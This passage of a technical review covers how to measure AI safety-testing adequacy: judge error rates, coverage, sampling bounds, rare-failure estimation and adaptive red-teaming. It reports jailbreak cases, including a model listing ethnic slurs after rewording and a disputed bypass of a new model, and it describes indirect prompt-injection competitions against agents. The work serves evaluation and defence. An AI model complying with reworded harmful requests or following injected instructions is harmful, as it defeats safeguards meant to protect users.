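Most large evaluations use language models as judges, because people can't read tens of thousands of responses. Before running ASTRAL, Ugarte and colleagues compared eight possible judges on 353 unsafe and 353 safe responses that they had labelled by hand. The best was GPT-3.5, which labelled about 9% of the unsafe responses as safe. LlamaGuard, a model designed for this task, labelled 64% of them as safe.

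A missed failure directly undermines a clean result. If a dangerous combination appears in only one probe and causes a failure there, the best of these judges would have a 9% chance of missing the failure. False alarms don't invalidate a clean result, but they can greatly inflate the reported number of failures. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the safe responses. If 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, a judge with these error rates would flag about 90 of them and about 240 safe ones.

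This problem was even worse for Moshood and colleagues. Their three judge models, by majority vote, flagged 312 cases as ones where a model refused the original request but complied with the reworded one. Three researchers then checked each case and confirmed only 19, or 6%. In 159 cases, the reworded request no longer had the same harmful intent. In most of the others, the model hadn't really complied.

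The 19 confirmed failures still matter because both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests, so a test suite of only those requests would have made them look very reliable. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when the request was worded differently, and did so again in all four repeats.

Nobody checked the responses that the three judges passed, so the number of failures they missed is unknown. Checking a random sample of those responses would have been useful.

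### Covering neurons, claims or requirements instead

A tester who can't list the factors of a prompt may be able to measure coverage another way. For ordinary software, the usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, since almost any input executes all the code.

Neuron coverage is an alternative that measures the share of a network's units, or "neurons", that at least one test input activates. Nobody has to invent a list of factors, because the network already has a fixed set of neurons. But in 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and that their inputs were less natural. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that more neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean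 finding more errors.

Activating every neuron at least once is like testing software with every browser and every database at least once, without tracking which combinations were tested. A neuron can also take part in many different computations, so activating it in one context provides little evidence about the others. Some researchers have tried covering combinations of neurons, but a model with millions of neurons has too many combinations to test, and it still isn't clear which ones matter for safety.

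Moshood and colleagues instead count the safety claims that developers make about their own models. They found 56 such claims in selected parts of the documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be checked by prompting the model, and the 97 harmful requests were relevant to just 17 of those. The researchers had suitable prompts for nine claims that implied the model should refuse, and they found counterexamples to six. This method shows which published claims a benchmark leaves untested, but it doesn't cover failures that no claim mentions.

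*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to test a program that a language model has written from a prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program leaves out the last rule. Two ordinary tests execute every line of this program, achieving full code coverage, but don't reveal that the rule is missing.

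Tambon and colleagues' method splits the prompt into separate requirements, then artificially increases the attention that a language model gives to one of them. If this makes the model rate a test as more consistent with the prompt, the test counts as covering that requirement. They tried the method on faults that a random selection of tests had missed. New tests aimed at the uncovered requirements caught 48.9% of these faults in one benchmark and 57.4% in another, while tests aimed at unexecuted lines of code caught 18.2% and 23.5%.

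This is a large improvement, but the method tests the finished program, not the language model that wrote it. It also depends on a prompt that lists what the program should do.

### What coverage is still good for

Combination coverage is much easier to justify as a way to find gaps in a test suite than as proof that a system is safe. Kuhn illustrates this with four tests of a system that has four yes/no factors. There are six pairs of factors, each with four combinations of values, and the tests contain 19 of the resulting 24 combinations. A tester can easily list the missing five and write tests for them. If the factors were "in French", "in slang", "role-play" and "long conversation", the tester might find that no test was both in French and in slang, which is easy to overlook in a suite of several thousand. A program can find this gap by counting labels, without querying the model.

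Some evidence suggests that these gaps predict failures in image recognition. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including its digit and average darkness. With digits rotated by 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76% of images when every pair of factor values had appeared in its training data, and 51% when at least one pair was new. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

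Kuhn gives another example, in which a model has to find aeroplanes in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse when applied to Northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 images from Northern California worked just as well in the south. The reason may be that the smaller dataset covered more pairs of image features. The southern images lacked 12% of the pairs found in the northern ones, while the northern images lacked only 2% of the southern pairs.

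These results depend on choosing the right factors, as the experiment with digits shows. One of its four factors recorded where each image fell on a map of visual features that another network had learned. When Cody and colleagues left this factor out, the relationship between coverage and accuracy disappeared. A tester could not have told from the coverage score that the remaining factors were the wrong ones.

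With 20 factors and five values each, testing every combination would take 9.5 × 10^13 probes. A pairwise covering array needs only 50 to include every pair of values from different factors, so it is an obvious thing to try. Its advantage over random selection is modest, because 50 random probes would cover about 87% of the pairs on average. The array guarantees the other 13% without extra probes, which may be worthwhile if one of those pairs is, say, a weapons question in a language that the developers rarely test.

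### Measuring how many factors a failure needs

Defenders of the method could point out that nobody would have guessed the six-factor limit for ordinary software without measuring it. Language models might have a similar limit for a reasonable set of factors, such as topic, language, style and length. If nearly all their failures depended on three factors or fewer, about 1,500 probes would cover the relevant combinations of 20 factors with five values each, not counting repeat runs.

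To find out, researchers could collect a large number of confirmed failures and describe each by the same list of factors. They would then vary the factors in each failure, repeat every version enough times to estimate its failure rate, and have people check the judge's verdicts. A failure's interaction strength is the smallest number of factor values that must be held fixed to keep the failure rate high when everything else changes. Plotting these strengths would produce a curve like Kuhn's.

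The request for slurs shows what this would involve. The reworded version that worked differed from the refused one in at least three ways: it named a different ethnic group, changed who the answer was for, and asked more neutrally which slurs people would use. These changes can be combined in 2^3 = 8 ways, including making none of them. Running each combination 50 times would take 400 responses and might show that changing the group was enough by itself, or that the model complied only when all three changes were made together.

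It would be just as important to write new prompts with the same factor values but different wording and check whether they fail too. If they usually didn't, the failure would depend on something other than the listed factors, and the measured strength would mean little.

The language model experiments described above don't go this far. Ugarte and colleagues break down ASTRAL's failures by one factor at a time, so their counts don't show which combinations caused them. Moshood and colleagues often applied several rewordings in a row and attributed each result to the last one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave for future work the search for the particular orders that cause failures.

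Arif and colleagues probably come closest with TESTIFAI. They disturbed the inputs of four image-recognition systems and one language system in up to four ways, each at six levels from none to severe. For the language system, the disturbances were synonyms, typos, contractions and changes in punctuation. They then trained a separate model on the results for one or two disturbances at a time and used it to predict accuracy under three or four. Its average error across the tests was below 7%.

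Arif and colleagues use a prediction model that can learn how pairs of disturbances interact, so they don't have to assume that disturbances act independently. Under that assumption, a system that was 90%, 80% and 70% accurate under three separate disturbances would be about 50% accurate under all three, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The model's success suggests that, for these systems, most of the effect of three or four disturbances can be predicted from the effects of one or two.

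This gives some support to testing at low strengths, but it doesn't settle the question for language models. The language system was RoBERTa, a comparatively small model that only had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. The predictions were also of average accuracy over a thousand pairs of questions. A safety tester wants to know whether an unusual combination makes a model do something dangerous, and a few such cases would barely change the average.

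## Sampling: bounding the failure rate instead of covering inputs

Combination coverage requires a list of factors, and nobody has one for free text. A tester can instead draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and claim only that the failure rate is below some value p. The number of prompts needed then depends on p and the confidence the tester wants, not on the number of possible inputs.

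If a system's failure rate is p, a randomly drawn probe passes with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent probes all pass is

(1 − p)^n.

The formula also works for models that sample their responses, because p is the chance that a random prompt and the model's random response to it produce a failure. A model that fails on only one of 10^500 equally likely prompts would pass almost any random test, but the tester's claim would still be true because the model's failure rate is tiny.

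### A common failure: wrong answers about voting

Shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong. The report's figures come from a study of seven AI products done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

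At that rate, the chance that 20 independent questions all get correct answers is 0.861^20, or about 5%, so a tester who asked 20 questions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, so eight questions would be enough for the same confidence. Copilot, at one in four, would take 11 questions, and ChatGPT, at one in ten, would take 29. Only 5.9% of all the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, and a 95% chance of finding one of those would take about 50 questions.

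These rates apply to a particular set of questions and a particular judge. The researchers used the exact wording of popular searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that also counted incomplete answers and found that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

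When no failure appears, a tester can use the same formula to ask which failure rates would have made a clean result unlikely. The usual standard is a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean probes. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.001% takes 299,572.

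If n probes produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, such as AdvBench, Kaur gives the exact limit as 0.57%, or one failure in 174.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra probes: about 3/p are needed for 95% confidence, 4.6/p for 99%, and 6.9/p for 99.9%. Lowering p, the bound on the failure rate, takes many more, since every tenfold reduction requires ten times as many probes.

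Random sampling also works fairly well when the judge misses some failures. If it misses 9% of them, as the best judge in the ASTRAL experiment did, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n, provided that the judge doesn't systematically miss one kind of failure. False alarms are a bigger problem. The same judge flagged 2.4% of safe responses, so a perfectly safe system would get about 72 flags in 3,000 probes, and people would have to check them all before reporting that no failures were found.

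### How much a clean result should change a tester's mind

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses. Either the system fails at an elevated rate p, or it fails at an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

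Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean probes is 5% at the elevated rate and 22% at the acceptable one, so Λ, the ratio of the two chances, is about 0.22. A tester who started with even odds should still think there is an 18% chance that the system has the elevated rate. The result is weaker evidence than "95% confidence" suggests because a system with the acceptable rate would probably have failed at least once too.

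A test of the same size provides hardly any evidence about rarer failures. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean probes give Λ = 0.77, which reduces the chance that the rate is 0.1% from 50% to 44%.

Kaur calculates how many clean probes different standards of evidence require when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
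| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100.

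A testing budget limits how far any one result can move the odds, and Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling. For a budget of N probes and a required likelihood ratio of τ, a clean result can meet the standard only if p is above roughly

−ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 probes, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this boundary is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. For any type of failure rarer than that, a clean result within the budget cannot even halve the odds, however varied the prompts are. Kaur thinks developers should in that case stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

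Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure, and finds that for 520 prompts the clean result is the stronger evidence whenever p is above 0.133%. This is correct but easy to misunderstand, because a single failure can also favour the safer hypothesis. As Kaur notes, it does so once p exceeds twice that rate, or about 0.27%. At p = 1%, for example, the two hypotheses predict about 5.2 and 2.6 failures, so seeing only one favours the safer hypothesis. The two results therefore support opposite hypotheses, with the clean result stronger, only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

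### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench and a 73% chance of passing all 313 in StrongREJECT.

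Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Suppose a new version of a model lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting the improvement would be 15% with the smallest suite, 23% with AdvBench and 59% with the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each version.

The audit doesn't measure the quality of the prompts, because its calculation uses only the size of each suite. The suites also measure different things. The 250 prompts that Kaur counts for XSTest are harmless requests, meant to catch models that refuse too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

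### Similar prompts count for less

The formulas assume independent probes, but people often build benchmarks by writing several versions of a few templates. A model that passes one version will often pass the others, so 100 such prompts may provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones.

The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which would reduce AdvBench's 520 prompts to about 153.

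If ρ were 0.1, Anthropic's 160 conversations about influence operations, ten for each scenario, would count as about 84 independent ones, and a clean result would put an upper bound of roughly 3.5% on the failure rate instead of 1.9%. If ρ were 1, there would be only 16 independent results, and the bound would be about 17%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every outcome is the same, and so has to take it from another test or assume a cautious value.

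Different wordings of the same request can produce harmful responses at very different rates. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more persuasive. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts, but to one of its rewrites 19% of the time.

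A report also needs to state whether it counts failures per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

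### Test prompts and real prompts

A limit on the failure rate holds only for the distribution that the probes came from. Suppose a model fails on every question about a new tax form, and these questions make up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 20 real prompts in April. A test with 3,000 probes would find no failures 97% of the time, but the model would fail on 5% of real prompts in April. Without some assumption connecting the two distributions, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use.

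Kaur measured the gap for two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the collection mostly represents ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

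The election study avoided part of this problem by using real searches, but its results still depended on which voters it represented. An English-only sample would have missed that 32% of responses to Spanish questions about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer can get closer to real use by testing on past traffic or running a small beta test. OpenAI's simulation of internal Codex use follows the same idea. Past traffic is a weaker guide to future attacks, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it every day and share it with others. A prompt that had almost no weight in the test distribution may then become common within a week.

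### A billion queries

Even a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion queries. According to Angell and colleagues, people send language models billions of queries every day.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three billion probes without a failure to be 95% confident that a billion queries will produce fewer than one failure on average. Testing before release therefore has to be three times as large as the use it is meant to cover. At 1.6 cents per probe, as in the example of the clinic's form, running these probes would cost $48 million, not including the cost of judging the responses.

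After release, real traffic provides a sample of the right size from the right distribution. But by then, the failures have already reached users.

### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure appeared. Testers usually know more, such as how many kinds of behaviour they have seen and how often each occurred. Ecologists use the same sort of information to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest.

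The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If f₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in n random probes, the estimated chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind is

f₁/n.

This is because, if a randomly chosen probe had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of behaviour only if no other probe showed the same kind. That is true of f₁ of the n probes.

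Suppose 10,000 probes reveal 19 kinds of failure, of which 12 appear once, five appear twice and two appear three times. The next probe has an estimated 0.12% chance of revealing a new kind. A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts that another 10,000 probes would find 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new kinds, so the tester clearly hasn't finished. If every kind had appeared at least ten times, the estimated chance of a new one would be zero. The Good-Toulmin formula becomes unreliable when the number of new probes exceeds the number already run.

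*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to test other software. Each input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the code can count as its species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. The theory did not guarantee this, because it assumes independent random draws, and AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program.

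*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if no error has appeared, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour also serves as an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. This is because any error would be a new behaviour.

For a language model, the tester has to decide what counts as a kind of behaviour. If the only kinds are "pass" and "fail" and every test passes, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic. If every differently worded response counts as a separate kind, nearly every kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to 100%. A fuzzer can use a program's paths as a natural level between these extremes, but it isn't clear what the equivalent is for a conversation.

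Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, group responses by meaning. In their example, a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them only once. The estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 3/15 = 20%, close to their assumed true value of 21%. With so few responses, one more or one fewer answer given only once would have changed the estimate to 27% or 13%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when the estimate depends heavily on single observations. In 360 experiments, mostly with artificial data and word counts, the correction made estimates from small samples more stable.

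Even with large samples, the Good-Turing estimate has a wide guaranteed margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee whose margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and for 10,000 probes at 95% confidence it is about five percentage points. The actual error is often much smaller, but the rule of three gives developers a tighter firm limit on rare failures, at 0.03% if none of the 10,000 probes fail. Good-Turing is probably more useful for deciding whether to continue a search that is still finding something new.

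*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a machine learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably, as well as ones it has never met. It applies the method to edge sensing, where small devices interpret sensor data locally and the possible states are easier to list than the topics of a conversation.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful response. Jones and colleagues use these chances to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate each prompt's failure rate, rather than recording only whether it failed, and extrapolate from the highest rates in the sample to the highest rate in a much larger set of prompts.

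The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the failure rate that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the logarithm of the failure rate by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10^−4, the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would almost certainly be clean, yet it would contain signs of a much riskier prompt in a larger set.

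In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error here, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

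A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled at least 100 full responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts, so a different sample can change it considerably. The experiments extrapolated to sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would require a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and real prompts come from the same distribution, so the fitted curve may no longer apply if a new type of attack appears after release.

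Angell and colleagues later tested forecasts based on the probability of any harmful response rather than of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests, they accurately predicted the highest failure rate among the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, almost every original request presumably had versions in both.

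### Probabilities too small to sample

If a failure happens once in ten million prompts, a tester needs about 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Importance sampling can reduce this number by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimated failure rate for that selection.

Suppose a model fails only on prompts containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in one prompt in a million, and the model fails on a tenth of those, so the true failure rate is one in ten million. A tester who knows about the phrase can put it in half of the probes. That makes it 500,000 times as common as in real use, so the tester gives each failure a weight of 1/500,000. If 50 out of 1,000 probes fail, the estimated rate is 50/(1,000 × 500,000), which is the correct one in ten million. A tester who doesn't know about the phrase will almost certainly see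 no failures in 1,000 ordinary probes, and will estimate a rate of zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that doesn't require finding a failing input. They used three very small language models and eight artificial distributions of text, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. A model "failed" when it predicted a particular next token. They found the true probabilities of failure, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

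The importance sampling methods searched automatically for inputs that made the target token more likely. The alternative used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It split each input's activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the activation method and then ordinary sampling.

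Wu and Hilton are still interested in the activation approach because searching for an input may be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

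Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that the ranking depends on how one scores errors. The search methods often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have, to adjust all the estimates before scoring them. Without that adjustment, the zeros count as serious errors.

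Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a one in 100 million chance, for example, can be split into eight steps that each have a one in ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and varies them slightly. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method matched or beat the older activation method on all three models. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it usually overestimates, a bias that a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer.

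These experiments concern single tokens from tiny models, not harmful answers from a commercial chatbot. Angell and colleagues come closer to that case by estimating how often a model's randomly sampled responses to a fixed prompt are harmful. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per request.

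Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so one study created a less safe version of each model by shifting its activations away from refusal. The study sampled responses from that version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

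This method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester with only a chat window can't use it. It can also miss failures if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original. The smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion, are particularly hard to check. The ordinary samples used for comparison had only 10,000 responses each and would almost certainly have contained no failures even at a true rate of one in a million.

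## Adaptive red-teaming: searching for failures instead of covering inputs

A random sample of prompts shows how often a model fails, but attackers use each answer to decide what to try next. A red team that does the same can use a few hundred probes to find a failure that millions of random prompts would probably miss.

### How one answer guides the next

Suppose a model fails only when ten features of a prompt all have the right values, and each feature has ten possible values. One combination in 10^10 fails, so a tester trying prompts at random would need about ten billion attempts on average. But if the model's refusal weakens slightly each time a feature is right, the tester can change one feature at a time and keep the value that weakens it most. That takes at most nine new probes per feature, or 91 in total including the first.

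If the refusal stays the same until all ten features are right, the failure is isolated, and the refusals give no clue about which features are already right. An adaptive tester then needs about five billion probes on average, as many as someone who works through the combinations in any order.

A red team has to read the whole response to find any clues in it, instead of recording only "pass" or "fail". A hesitant refusal can show where to look next, even though the judge counts it as a pass.

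Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a guided search reduces the number of test runs needed to find a failure. One of their AI agents controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. With random starting poses, a tester needed a median of about 110,000 runs to see it fall. The researchers then trained a second network to predict which poses were risky and ran the agent only from the riskiest pose in each batch, which reduced the number to 33. In a driving simulator, the same approach cut the number of runs from 1,000 to five.

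The finished agent fell too rarely for the predictor to learn from its failures, so the predictor learned from earlier versions that fell more often. This works only if the earlier versions fail in related ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether that holds for language models. It describes a public competition to make AI agents misbehave through instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. Attacks that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closer relative, succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. A search that learned only from Qwen's failures would therefore have had little chance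 of finding Opus's.

Adaptive search also did well on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using the same number of queries for each. A program that repeatedly altered its most promising prompts found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 23 for an earlier automated tool, 18 for fixed templates and 12 for human experts.

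If one campaign misses a weakness, a later one may find it, but only if the red team keeps looking in new places. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers repeated rounds of automated tests, human red-teaming and real incidents. Let q_t be the chance that round t leads to the repair of a weakness that all earlier rounds missed. The chance that the weakness survives every round is the product of the terms (1 − q_t). This product shrinks to zero if the q_t add up to infinity, which can happen even when they keep falling, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the chance of repair starts at 1/4 and halves each round, the q_t add up to only 1/2, and the weakness has about a 58% chance of surviving every round.

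### Matching the attackers

A red team has to think of what the system's attackers and users will try, which is a far smaller set than every possible input, though its size depends on who is counting. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe the attack strategies used in their competition. This produced more than 150,000 descriptions, which they sorted into nearly 1,000 groups and then merged into 27 strategies. A red team that tries all 27 has matched the participants only at that coarse level, because two attacks that use the same strategy can look very different, and perhaps only one of them works.

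*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) makes the match between red team and attackers a formal requirement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. To argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe, a red team lists the strategies that users or the AI itself might pursue, designs tasks that stand in for those strategies, and shows that the system can't do the tasks even after being trained on them. The red team must also be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding such strategies. It can miss some, provided that users and AI systems are unlikely to find them either.

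Clymer and colleagues accept that this could be difficult to justify. One reason is that a red team probably won't find the best scaffolding for every task, scaffolding being the software that developers and users build around a model to make it more capable. The developer therefore has to argue that improvements to scaffolding will be small, or promise to monitor them and test again. Another reason is that users may together put far more effort into breaking a model than its evaluators did.

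The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the difference in effort between testers and users. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Ten thousand users would match that by spending six minutes each. Within days, a well-known red-teamer announced a bypass. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as real, but Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the technique didn't get past the model's safety classifiers. People therefore disagree about whether the testers missed anything.

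Hours are also a poor measure because skill varies widely. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last. A random group of five players would have about a 13% chance of including nobody who solved it.

A developer could collect better evidence by planting weaknesses in a model and counting how many the red team finds. It could also have two teams test the same model without communicating. If the second team finds 30 kinds of failure and the first team also found 20 of them, the first team probably finds about two-thirds of what a comparable team can. This estimate would be too high if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of failure.

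Both teams are likely to miss the same failures if they work from the same brief. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and reports 22,500 simulated attacks that varied the instructions given to the same attacking model. Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. Naming a broad area of risk or one very specific harm worked better than anything in between. The paper concludes that the instructions limit which harms a campaign can find, so the organisers, knowingly or not, choose its coverage in advance.

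Opening red-teaming to the public can widen the range of things testers try. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm and aren't diverse enough. It describes three exercises from late 2024. One enrolled 457 US residents to test a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide, and another looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Such volunteers may represent ordinary users better than security experts do, but they probably represent determined attackers less well.

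### How much a failed campaign proves

Suppose a red team tries to break a model and fails. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with two elicitation rates. The first, q1, is the probability that the campaign would produce a failure from an unsafe model. The second, q0, is the probability that it would produce one from an acceptable model. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), so it provides

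|log₂[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

bits of evidence. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were, which is 3.17 bits. A tester who started with even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if it elicited harm from an unsafe model at a rate of 0.1% per prompt and from an acceptable one at half that rate.

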